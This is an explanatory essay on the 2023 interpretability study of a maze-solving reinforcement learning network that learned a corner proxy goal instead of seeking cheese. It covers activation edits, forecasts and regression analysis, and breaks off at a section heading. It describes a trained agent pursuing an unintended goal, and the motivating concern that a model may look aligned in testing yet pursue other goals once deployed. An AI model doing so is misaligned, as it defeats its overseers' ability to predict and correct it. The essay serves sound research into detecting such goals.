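# How prior knowledge shaped the search for cheese-seeking and corner-seeking in a maze-solving network

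## The maze agent and what was known before anyone looked inside it

In 2023 a small team led by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, studied the inside of a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. This was interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Other researchers had trained the network, always with the cheese in the top-right part of the maze. They had already shown that agents trained this way tend to head for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

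This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The proxy goal coincided with the rewarded goal during training but no longer does. Here the proxy goal, called the corner proxy, is to reach the top-right region of the maze, where the cheese always was during training.

Turner's team found places inside the network that track the cheese, and could weaken the pull of the cheese or strengthen the pull of the corner by editing the numbers there. The results raise the broader hope that researchers could open a network whose goal nobody knows and read the goal off its internals. How far they support that hope depends on how much the team already knew when it started, which was a good deal.

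### The task and the network

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of simple video-game environments that OpenAI built to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. Procgen generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which opens walls at random but never joins two cells that a path already connects. The finished maze has no loops or unreachable areas, so exactly one shortest route links any two open squares. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and solid wall fills the rest of the 25×25 grid around the smaller ones.

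The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At each step the network receives the whole maze as a 64×64 colour image and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. Reaching the cheese gives the only reward, +10, and ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later attempt to reproduce the work, adds that an episode also ends after 500 steps without success.

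Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. After a stretch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the estimate and lowers the rest, but it limits how far one update can shift them. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents had only a mild incentive to hurry, because each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.999, so cheese 100 steps away counts for about 9.05 instead of 10.

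The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, so each number it produces depends on only a small region of that input. The layers are arranged in three blocks of five, following a design called IMPALA. Each block starts with one convolution, followed by two "residual" units of two convolutions each. The network adds each unit's input to that unit's output. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent part of the original design, so the network has no memory and its next move depends only on the current image.

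An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes one image, and a channel is one grid of activations at a layer. Turner's team did most of its work at a layer about halfway through the network, after the first residual unit of the second block. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which collects the team's results, reports 128 channels at this layer. Each is a 16×16 grid, so the layer has 32,768 activations per image. Positions in the grid correspond roughly to positions in the picture. If a channel responded to vertical walls, for example, its grid would have high numbers along those walls and low numbers elsewhere. The grid would show the walls' locations only coarsely, because each row of 16 positions covers 25 squares.

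### What the earlier experiments had shown

The corner proxy was deliberate. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had proposed using a navigation task with a location proxy to induce goal misgeneralization; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea to 2019. Langosco and colleagues built the task by altering the Procgen maze, which normally places the cheese at random, so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. After training an agent on these altered mazes, they tested it in ordinary ones, where it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

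Langosco and colleagues give no failure percentage for this test, but they plot the agent's average reward. Readers can estimate the success rate from the plot because the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, so an average reward of 7 would mean that it reached the cheese in 70% of episodes. They do give a percentage for a related experiment, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

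Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese could lie in training. David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, proposed this experiment, which produced the network in Turner's study. Mini and colleagues count fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n×n squares, though the caption of the original plot gives sizes up to 16. Reward in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it did not improve faster. Once the cheese could lie anywhere in a region, going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed a reward, yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

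Turner's team worked mainly on the 5×5 network. Mini and colleagues later found that the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs where the cheese lay outside the 5×5 region and off the route to the corner, far more often than an agent that ignored cheese would. Earlier work gave Turner's team good reason to expect some corner proxy in the 5×5 network, but very little information about how the network would trade off the corner against the cheese in any given maze.

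Langosco and colleagues also offered a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, and it shows where prior knowledge enters even on paper. Take the path τ that a policy follows in the new environment. The policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward there and if its path is, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of "devices", meaning policies that simply map observations to actions without any goal:

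p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Bayes' rule then says which goal the path points to. The probability of a goal R given the path is proportional to the probability of the path given R, times the prior probability of R:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · p(R)

The calculation requires a list of candidate goals and a prior for each. Langosco and colleagues specified these for a 20×20 gridworld, where every accessible square could be a candidate goal. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "agent" for simulated paths that kept going to the old goal location, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a policy with one memorised route. They did not apply the method to the maze networks, and they concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. They proposed "navigate to the upper right corner" as a hypothesis to describe the behaviour in the mazes, but noted that other objectives might also explain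 it.

### Vector fields and decision squares

A single run shows only one path, which is partly random because the network outputs probabilities. To see the whole policy at once, Ulisse Mini of Turner's team proposed drawing it as a vector field. The researchers place the mouse on each free square of a maze, run the network, and draw an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. If the network gives 0.6 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.2 to up, and 0.05 each to down and staying put, the arrow is (0.5, 0.15), which points right and slightly up. The arrows trace the mouse's likely route from the start, and comparing the fields before and after an edit to the network shows the edit's effect on every square.

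The picture loses some information, because a square where the mouse is equally likely to go left or right gets the same zero-length arrow as a square where it is certain to stay put.

The other tool is the decision square, where the path from the start to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The agent's action probabilities at that square show which branch it favors. If the cheese is on the path to the corner, there is no decision square, and an agent that reaches the cheese could have been heading for either one. Because the mazes have no loops, a maze has at most one decision square for any placement of the cheese.

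Without this restriction, success rates are hard to interpret. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that even a randomly moving agent usually reaches a goal object before time runs out in its simplified 5×5 mazes. Mini and colleagues therefore discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the 5×5 training region, which reduced their sample from 10,000 mazes to 5,239.

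### The order of events

The dates matter because they fix what each group could have known.

- May 2021: Langosco and colleagues release the first version of their paper, with the maze result in it. On 23 June a forum account follows, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. "Objective robustness failure" was their earlier name for goal misgeneralization.
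- 2022: the paper appears in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, now with the experiment on region size.
- Early 2023: Turner's team, working in a mentorship programme called SERI MATS, has chosen the 5×5 network and finished a first round of experiments. It asks readers to forecast the results before it publishes them.
- 11 March 2023: the main post comes out, with the cheese vector and the channels that track the cheese.
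- Later in 2023: a post on the top-right vector follows, then one on the statistics of the agent's behaviour.
- October 2023: Mini and colleagues gather the results in a paper.

Hubinger had proposed this kind of failure before anyone trained the agent, and the agent's tendency to go to the corner had been published well over a year before Turner's team looked inside the network.

### Where the known answer could get in

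Prior knowledge could influence which network the team chose, what it tested, and how it named what it found. These are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the others.

Prior knowledge most plainly shaped the choice of network. "We chose this network because it exhibits goal misgeneralization," Mini and colleagues write, adding that it is large enough to be a challenge and that mazes are easy to visualise. This was sensible for their purpose, since a network with two conflicting goals is a good place to look for both. But a team that picked a network at random might search for a hidden proxy goal where none exists, and even persuade itself that it had found one. Mini and colleagues ran little risk of that, so their success leaves open how often the same methods would appear to find a proxy goal in a network that has none.

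Knowledge of the answer also shaped the choice of tests. The decision square is defined in terms of the top-right corner, so nobody could have marked one without already suspecting that the corner mattered. The same is true of the team's contrast pairs. Each consists of two inputs that differ in one chosen respect, and the researchers subtract the activations for one from those for the other. One pair differs in whether the maze contains cheese, and another in whether an open path leads to the extreme top-right. Someone unfamiliar with the network could also have varied the wall colour, the size of the maze, the number of dead ends or the distance from the start, and would have had no particular reason to begin with the corner. Knowing the answer spared the team a search through all the other tests, but the tests they chose could still fail, and some did.

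Naming the goal is subtler, because two people can agree on every arrow in a vector field and still disagree about what the goal is. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so "go to the top-right corner", "keep moving up and right" and "get far away from the start" would lead to much the same route in most mazes. The original researchers changed their own description. In their forum account, jbkjr and Langosco classed the maze failure as a proxy in the space of actions, like "move right", but the published paper calls it a location proxy. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, an agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was heading for the end wall or just moving right. When they let it pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 trials. They report no comparable test for the maze.

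Turner's team adopted the existing label and expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. In some mazes, however, the agent settles somewhere other than the cheese or the corner, often well below the top right. By its own account, the team dismissed these mazes as exceptions until shortly before the main post came out. This is the clearest sign that prior knowledge affected the work.

All of this differs from hindsight bias in the psychological sense, which Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975. People who know how something turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than it seemed beforehand. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants gave the actual outcome a mean probability of 60.66% when instructed to judge in hindsight and 49.54% when instructed to judge in foresight. Psychologists also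 separate the bias into parts. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measures how foreseeable an outcome seems, how inevitable it seems, and how people remember their own earlier expectations. In that study, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, but their ratings of foreseeability and inevitability fell.

Hindsight bias is an error in judging how predictable something was. The usual remedy is to write the prediction down first, as Turner's team did, which stops researchers from misremembering what they expected. But it doesn't correct for the team's choice of a network with a known proxy, or for a forecasting question that already mentioned the corner.

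Researchers can reasonably use what they already know about a network's goal when they study how the network represents it. If changing an activation sends the mouse somewhere else, that effect is real regardless of what gave them the idea to change it.

The same result is harder to use as evidence that researchers could uncover a goal nobody suspected, which is partly what motivates Mini and colleagues. They argue that behavioural tests can mislead because a model may appear aligned and then competently pursue an unintended goal in deployment, and that understanding its internal goals would help predict what it does in new contexts. An investigator in that position might have only the training mazes, where the routes to the cheese and the corner are nearly the same, and no hint that the corner matters. The maze results show that the network contains something for her to find, but not how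 likely she is to find it. Measuring that would require blind identification, in which people name a network's learned goal without being told what it is or how the network was trained. The test would need to cover a number of networks, including some with no proxy goal.

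## The predictions written down before the results were published

During the project, members of Turner's team individually booked predictions, which means writing down what one expects, usually with a probability, before seeing the result. They wanted to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias" and to notice what they could actually predict and what surprised them.

After the first phase of experiments, Turner invited outsiders to make predictions too, in a post titled *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the forum name TurnTrout. A weekly digest of forum posts dates the invitation to between 27 February and 5 March 2023, six to twelve days before the main post made the results public on 11 March. Turner promised to publish whatever the outcome, and asked forecasters not to treat the announcement as a sign that the methods had worked. Researchers share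 failures less often than successes, so hearing about a project is some reason to expect that it worked.

### What outsiders had to predict

The questionnaire begins with facts about training, including the 5×5 cheese region and the mouse's starting corner. Forecasters then answered open-ended behavioural questions about what the agent would do with cheese outside that region, which features of a maze would matter, and what algorithm the network might use. An appendix lists ten distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the decision square. For each one, it asks for the probability that shortening it while the others stay fixed makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese.

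Forecasters predicted whether the team could edit the model's activations so that the agent reached the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99% less often, while reducing its visits to the corner by no more than a quarter. An agent that used to reach the corner in 50% of mazes would still have to reach it in at least 37.5%. Turner ruled out the trivial solution of copying in activations from an identical maze with the cheese at the top right. Forecasters also predicted whether editing a small share of activations by hand could send the agent to a range of chosen squares in at least 75% of mazes. Finally, they predicted whether linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to activations, could recover the cheese's coordinates with more than 70% accuracy.

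Forecasters divided 100% probability among three possibilities for the network's internal goals. It might have a single "mesa objective", a goal that it learned in training and plans towards. It might have several goals that become active in different contexts, or it might have "something else weirder". The team had a stake in the answer because its project grew out of shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals, each active in situations like those in which it earned reward.

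The last part compares the network's action probabilities with its estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose a step left leads to a square with an estimate of 5 and a step right leads to a square with an estimate of 10. The two outputs agree if right is the most probable action. Forecasters estimated how often the outputs would agree at decision squares, across all squares of test mazes, and in training mazes. If the outputs disagreed at a decision square, the agent would tend to take the branch with the lower estimated reward.

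### What the questions gave away

A forecaster could learn a lot about the results from the form. Turner introduced the network as "one of the goal misgeneralization agents" and linked to the paper that described its failure. The definition of the decision square introduced the idea of a corner goal to anyone who had never considered it. The probe question specified the layer at which the team did most of its work.

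Two questions are even closer to the published results. One is whether the team "will conclude" that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the top-right corner. The other is whether some influences on the agent's decisions are stored in an obviously interpretable way. The example given is a positive activation that represents where the agent is "trying" to go, so that changing the activation changes the destination. This nearly describes the channel 55 result, which the team published days later.

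Turner later told a forecaster that he had included some questions to keep readers from working out exactly what the team had found. The team did not have answers to all of these questions, so some forecasts could not be graded. The extra questions made the form less revealing, but they did not hide the corner's importance, because the other questions referred to it in their wording.

### The public answers

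Seven people posted predictions in the thread, and at least one more linked to a private document. TurnTrout had asked for public comments because private documents make it harder to know what the community expects.

Some respondents already knew something about the results or the questions. One had "chatted with the team about their results a bit" and tried to reconstruct what they would have predicted without the spoilers. Another answered "from an earlier template", and so had seen some version of the questions before the public one. That respondent and one other said they had not looked at anyone else's answers. A commenter mentioned recent interpretability work on Heist, another Procgen game. The group was small and fairly well informed, and its answers cannot show what someone who knew nothing about the network would have predicted.

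Six of the seven answered at least some of the fixed questions. The table gives their answers on the most relevant points, with a dash where there was no usable number.

| Respondent | Team will conclude there are cheese and corner sub-policies | Agent has several contextual goals | Edits can cut cheese-getting by 90% | Edits to at most 0.1% of activations can retarget the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
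| Had talked with the team | 65% | 40% | – | 20% |
| Expected a search spreading out from cheese and mouse | "conclude what you want" | "depends on your definition" | 70% | 60% |
| Expected filters that push the mouse up and right | 70% | 60% | – | 20% |
| Used the earlier template | 60% | 20% | 66% | 62% |
| Answered only a few questions | 60% | – | – | 30% |
| Expected the mouse to get stuck between cheese and corner | 85% | 15% | 50% | 10% |

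The respondent with the earlier template added that the 60% would rise to 85% if "roughly" pursuing cheese meant pursuing it only when it was close to the top-right corner. The five numerical answers average 68%.

"Conclude what you want" identifies a real defect. Turner had asked people to forecast the team's conclusion, and the team would also decide whether the forecast had come true. Someone who thought the network was a tangle of heuristics could still answer 90% if they expected Turner's team to see two sub-policies in it. The respondent who had talked with the team was also puzzled by the phrase "we will conclude" in a question about retraining.

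The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers. Having a cheese sub-policy and a corner sub-policy is close to having several contextual goals, yet all four people who gave numbers for both thought several contextual goals less likely, at 34% on average against 70% for the sub-policies. Part of the gap may come from the "weirder" option, to which two of them gave 50% and 70%. We would also expect a gap if people were partly predicting the team's beliefs when they answered the sub-policy question, and four answers are too few to tell these explanations apart.

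### Predicting the corner without looking inside

All six people who described the agent's behaviour expected some pull towards the top right. One thought the simplest thing to learn was to go right in general and switch to the cheese when it was near. Another pointed out that the agent had little practice in moving down or left, and so would do worse when the cheese was in those directions. A third expected the agent to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, but to visit the top-right region first in very large ones.

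These forecasters had the hints already described as well as the training description, but their stated reasons mostly come from the training description, and none of them needed to cite the network's activations. If the cheese is always at the top right and the mouse always starts at the bottom left, a tendency to go up and right is an obvious thing for the network to learn.

These predictions set a baseline for any claim that the network's internals revealed the corner goal. An investigator might examine 32,768 activations and report that the agent seeks the top right, but outsiders could say the same after reading a few lines about training. The activations may well contain the information, but it would take blind identification to show that the investigator's conclusion came from them.

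The forecasters were worse at judging how strongly the cheese would influence the agent. The one with the earlier template would have been surprised if the agent reached more than 30% of cheeses placed at random in "the other two quadrants". *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports a later experiment in which the unmodified policy found the cheese in 40% of 1,000 mazes with cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner, which should be one of the hardest places. Another respondent was 75% confident that the agent would succeed less than 33% of the time with cheese at the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. The 40% figure can't settle that prediction, because it comes from full runs and the prediction was for a limited number of steps.

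Forecasters also disagreed widely on questions that could be settled only by studying the activations, so people could learn something from the experiments that they had not already guessed. For example, estimates of the chance that the mouse could be retargeted by editing at most 0.1% of activations ranged from 10% to 62%.

### How the forecasts fared

The question about reducing cheese-seeking is the easiest to grade. When the team subtracted the cheese vector in 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the cheese branch at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of 96%, and the probability of taking the corner branch rose. By that measure, the edit passed the 50, 70 and 90% thresholds and missed 99%. The three people who gave numbers had estimated a 50% to 70% chance of passing the 90% threshold, so they were right but not very sure. The comparison is imperfect because they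 were forecasting how often the agent would reach the cheese, not the median probability at one square. Turner had first tried the cheese vector in January, so he had a good idea of the answer when he wrote, or at least published, this question.

Retargeting is harder to score. The team could often redirect the mouse by changing one activation, or about eleven at once. Eleven of the 32,768 activations is 0.034%, well inside the 0.1% limit. But the edits also had to work in 75% of mazes for a range of destinations. When asked about the corners, Turner guessed a success rate of about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said he had not run the statistics. *Paper* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), which announced the October results, compares several versions of the edit. Changing all the cheese-tracking channels worked best, and changing channel 55 alone worked worst. The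 sceptics therefore look closer to right on the question as written. The respondent who had talked with the team gave the relevant reason, that 75% of mazes and a specific position "seems way too high". Those who gave about 60% were right that very small edits would have large effects.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network "pursues multiple context-dependent goals". Only one respondent had given that option a probability above 50%, while another had put 80% on a single objective. This is a weak test, because nobody had said in advance what evidence would distinguish several contextual goals from something weirder, and because the team settled on the option that fits shard theory best.

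On a literal reading, the answer to the sub-policy question is yes. The team still thought that the agent had a cheese goal and some kind of top-right goal, but it also said that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of the two, because in some mazes the mouse settles far from both places. This finding could not make the forecast wrong, because the wording was "at least two". The open-ended questions left room for other destinations, and one forecaster expected the mouse to wander if the cheese was in the bottom-right or top-left corner. Among the questions about internal goals that asked for a probability, only the "weirder" option let forecasters express a suspicion that the mouse had other destinations, and that option could cover anything.

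Other predictions remain ungraded. Eleven channels track the cheese, which suggests that a probe would have found the cheese's position but doesn't show how accurate the probe would have been. The predicted probability that the value and policy outputs would match at least 75% of the time at decision squares ranged from 20% to 85%. One person's probabilities add up to exactly 100% in each of the three settings, so that person apparently read Turner's cumulative thresholds as separate bins.

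### The case for conditional predictions

One commenter liked the exercise but asked whether the team had also written predictions of the form "If my assumption x holds, I expect ..." and matching predictions for when x fails. The commenter argued that without these, a wrong prediction leaves "quite a bit of freedom to explain the error away", so people can keep the assumptions they are most attached to. Nobody in the thread answered the question.

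The mazes where the agent settled below the top right show why this matters. Suppose a researcher assigns an 85% chance to the network having a corner goal, then sees the mouse stop halfway down the right-hand side. She can keep her prediction by calling the maze an exception or deciding that the corner goal is imprecise. A conditional prediction would have made this harder. She could have written that if the network has a corner goal, the mouse should end in the top-right region in nearly all mazes without cheese, but if it has only learned to move up and right, it should often stop in dead ends elsewhere. The same maze would then count against the first idea and in favour of the second. Turner's team did at first dismiss such mazes as exceptions, which is the kind of escape the commenter had described.

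As the commenter conceded, conditional predictions multiply quickly and become complicated. They also help only with the alternatives that someone thinks to write down. A form with three conditional questions about the corner would not have prompted anybody to consider, say, distance from the start.

### The team's own answers

At the end of the questionnaire, TurnTrout promised that the team would post its own answers in a retrospective. The team seems never to have posted one. The posts and comments that link back to the questionnaire, the latest from July 2024, include the March results but no retrospective. A few of the team's forecasts appeared elsewhere, including a 30% prediction for the top-right vector and an 80% prediction about other networks.

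Readers have only scattered pieces of the team's own predictions and reasoning, which is a loss because the full record could show what the public predictions cannot. Outsiders' forecasts show what people could guess from the form. The team members made their forecasts one by one as the experiments went along, so these would show which results surprised the people who chose the experiments, and how far their confidence in the corner goal exceeded the evidence. When a commenter asked how the findings bore on shard theory, Turner said that he had found the theory very helpful, but that a careful assessment would depend on his preregistered predictions and reasoning.

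The record also lacks a prediction for an important experiment. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive numbers in channel 55 would move the mouse, but he says he was too eager to find out to write down a prediction first.

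## Predicting when the agent goes to the cheese

When the cheese is outside the top-right region, the 5×5 network sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it by. Turner's team wanted to know whether features of the maze could predict which it would do. If they could, that would be a reason to think the network pursues different goals in different situations instead of picking one at random. Turner had made one prediction about this before the project began. The team also made a mistake in this part of the work, which it attributes to its own expectations.

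### From videos to a regression

The researchers started by watching recordings of the agent. It seemed more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was close to the cheese or to the top-right corner, and when the cheese was close to that corner. Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, turned these impressions into eleven features. Ten are distances between pairs of landmarks, measured in a straight line or along the maze's corridors. The eleventh is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the 25×25 grid.

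The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each feature x by a coefficient b, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The team also penalised large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of features that add little to the prediction towards zero. A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows.

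For the March post, Mini and colleagues fitted the model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. With four features, it predicted 83.3% of outcomes correctly. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 69.1% of the time, so the model avoided nearly half of that rule's errors. For the October paper, they used 5,239 runs and three features. They repeated the fit ten times, each time holding out a random fifth of the runs, and averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Even someone who knew the policy perfectly would get some mazes wrong, because the mouse's moves are partly random.

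| Feature | Coefficient in March | Coefficient in October | October accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | −2.786 | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path from decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 | 81.7% |
| Straight line from decision square to top-right 5×5 region | +1.326 | left out | – |

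These coefficients make sense if the distances are in standard deviations, which is a common rescaling. They can't be per square of distance, because cheese ten squares from the corner would then lower z by 14, and the October model would almost never predict that the mouse reaches the cheese. With distances in standard deviations, the October model gives the mouse a 79% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner lowers the chance to 49%. The same increase in either of the other distances lowers it only to about 70%.

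Two of the team's examples show how much the corner matters. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese that lies near its route to the top right. In another, the mouse starts two squares from cheese in the bottom left and doesn't go to it.

The team took the model's accuracy as evidence that the network's goal depends on context. The test could have failed, because the features might have predicted the agent's choices no better than the 71.4% baseline. But it could only rule out the explanation that those choices were unrelated to the features. An agent whose only goal was cheese, but which was worse at reaching it in mazes unlike those it trained on, would also be predictable from the position of the cheese.

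### Features that measure nearly the same thing

A commenter on the March post warned that the features were correlated and that even the signs of their coefficients might be misleading. For example, the cheese's distance to the top-right square is almost perfectly correlated with its distance to the 5×5 region around that square. Many different pairs of coefficients for two such features can fit the data about equally well, so a regression may give one feature a positive coefficient and the other a negative one.

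Statisticians measure this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. The team treated values above 4 as a warning. Six of the eleven features beat the baseline when used alone. Among those six, the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right had factors of 107.96 and 107.52. The other five features predict about 99% of the variation in each distance, and the uncertainty in each distance's coefficient is about ten times what it would be if the features were unrelated.

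The team responded by fitting the six-feature model to 2,000 random splits of the data and keeping the three features whose coefficients never changed sign. These make up the October model. (The paper lists one of them with a coefficient of +0.523 in the six-feature model, which looks like a misprint for −0.523, since the sign is negative everywhere else and reportedly never changed.) The cheese's distance from the corner is almost unrelated to the other two features, with a variance inflation factor of 1.05. Those two, the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese, still have a correlation of 0.886.

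That correlation explains the small losses in the last column of the table. The cheese's distance from the corner predicts 77.3% of outcomes by itself, and the other two distances together add about five points. Removing one of those two lowers accuracy by less than a point because the other can largely replace it. A loss of half a point is about 26 runs out of 5,239.

The team had better evidence than the regression for the effect of path distance. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. They looked at the probability of the first step towards the cheese. This matters because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to make a random wrong turn, so it could reach the cheese less often even if its tendency to head for the cheese were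 unchanged.

### The coefficient with the unexpected sign

In the March model, the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top-right 5×5 region. The team had expected the opposite because the mouse earned its rewards in training by reaching cheese near the corner. A decision made far from the corner resembles those rewarded moments less, so it should trigger less cheese-seeking. Mini and colleagues wrote that they were "confused" by the result and suspected it would disappear in a more sophisticated model.

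One reader suggested that if a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a long walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to go to the cheese. On this view, someone who believed in a cheese goal and a corner goal should have predicted the positive sign.

A geometric explanation is also possible. The decision square, the cheese and the corner form a triangle, and the regression holds fixed the cheese's distance from each of the other two points. The third side, from the decision square to the corner, is longest when the cheese lies directly between them. A larger value therefore means that the cheese is more nearly in the corner's direction. A mouse that tended to move up and right would get such cheese more often, whether or not it had the corner as a goal.

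The team left the feature out of the October model because its sign is unstable. Alone, it has the negative sign the team expected, but it predicts only 70.8% of outcomes, slightly worse than always guessing cheese. The team concluded it was a statistical artefact. The unstable sign is a defensible reason to be wary of the feature, though a feature can have a real effect that appears only when other features are held fixed. In a later five-feature model, the coefficient was again positive, at +1.239, and accuracy rose to 84.5%. The October model is easier to interpret, but it leaves out the one result that contradicted the team's expectations.

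### A prediction made before the project

The only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project started was to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for path distance. On the usual view of reinforcement learning, it shouldn't, because an agent that maximises discounted reward should respond to how far it has to walk. Based on shard theory, Turner thought that seeing cheese nearby might trigger cheese-seeking, much as smelling food can make a person hungry.

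The March results supported his view. The coefficient for straight-line distance was −0.623 with path distance also in the model, and the team made the effect one of its headline findings. Unlike the corner proxy, the effect had not been reported before in this network, and the coefficient could have been zero.

The evidence looks weaker after the follow-up. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy, and the researchers did not know why. Hand-made edits gave mixed results, partly because it is hard to change how close the cheese looks without changing something else. The coefficient was zero or positive in four of the twelve sister networks the team checked. Turner later said he would have left the effect out of the post's summary.

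The October paper is inconsistent about straight-line distance. In the main text, Mini and colleagues write that cheese-seeking is "perceptually activated by visual proximity to cheese". In the appendix, they are confident about path distance but "more cautious" about straight-line distance. They also say there that their conclusions held on the second batch, but they don't mention the failed check. The appendix's caution fits the evidence better. Turner's prediction may well be right, but these regressions do little to separate the predicted effect from that of path distance.

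### How the corner entered the design

All ten distances depend on the corner. Eight are measured to or from the top-right square or the 5×5 region, and the other two run to the cheese from the decision square, whose position depends on the corner. The eleventh feature, the cheese's distance from the grid's bottom-left, is the only one that doesn't depend on the corner. On its own, it predicted slightly worse than always guessing that the agent goes to the cheese. But it is a poor test of other ideas, because small mazes are padded to a 25×25 grid, so this distance depends partly on the size of the maze.

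The list of variables omits some obvious alternatives, such as the distance from the mouse's starting square to the cheese, or whether the branch leading to the cheese begins with a step up or right. In these mazes, cheese close to the top right also tends to be far from the start and above and to the right of the mouse, so the large coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner could reflect any of these. The regression is good evidence that the cheese's position matters, but it only weakly supports the claim that the mouse responds to the cheese's distance from the corner.

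In choosing mazes, the team also assumed that the mouse's other destination was the corner. Suppose that without cheese the mouse would settle halfway up the right-hand side. The important fork would then be where the path to the cheese leaves the path to that spot, and this fork may not be the decision square. If the cheese lay on the path to the corner but not on the path to that spot, the maze would have no decision square, and the team would discard it even though the mouse faced a choice.

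Mini and colleagues discarded 4,761 mazes, including all those without a decision square. The mazes without one would be a good test of the idea that the mouse pursues only the cheese and the corner. It would follow the same path toward either goal, so it should reach the cheese nearly every time. If it often missed the cheese, it must have been heading somewhere else or navigating badly. Mini and colleagues report no success rate for these mazes.

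The regression predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese. The October paper describes this as predicting whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the cheese's historical location, which treats every failure to reach the cheese as a trip to the corner. According to a footnote, the mouse reaches neither in some mazes. About 1,500 of the 5,239 runs ended without cheese, and the regression would give the same result whether the mouse spent them at the corner, in a dead end or wandering. Recording where the mouse ended up would have allowed a third category for runs that reached neither.

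### Seed 0

The team at first dismissed some mazes as exceptions, including seed 0, which was also one of its standard examples. A seed is the number Procgen uses to generate a maze. The March post uses seed 0 to explain what a decision square is, and the team later used it to tune the strength of one of its edits.

When the mouse ignores the cheese in seed 0, it settles near the middle of the right-hand side, far below the top-right 5×5 region. The team found several other mazes where something similar happens, but did not say how common they are.

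The vector field for seed 0 shows this clearly, so the team had the evidence for some time. Mini and colleagues explain that they dismissed it because they were looking for a mouse drawn to the cheese and to the top right, and corrected the mistake only shortly before the March post.

The researchers reported their numbers openly and read them correctly, but when the mouse stopped somewhere other than the corner, they saw this as a failure to reach the corner. A team that didn't know about the corner would have had no reason to call it a failure, and might have started by asking what was special about the place where the mouse stopped.

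Expectation probably also affected what readers saw. In the March post, the team invites readers to look through a set of vector fields for patterns in when the mouse goes to the cheese. The team admits in a footnote that its selection gives "a somewhat slanted view", because it wanted mazes that showed competent pursuit of the cheese and of the path to the corner. If readers came away with the idea of two goals, that was partly because of how the team had picked the examples.

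The correction, that two goals are too few, was also incomplete because it didn't identify what draws the mouse to the middle of the right-hand side. The statistics didn't change either. The October analysis still sorts mazes by the fork between cheese and corner and counts only whether the mouse reached the cheese. The mouse may have a third goal, or it may have a rough tendency to go up and right that works in most mazes but strands it in others. One could check by collecting the squares where the mouse settles and seeing whether the route from there to the corner usually begins with a step left or down.

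### Several goals, or one goal learned in too few places

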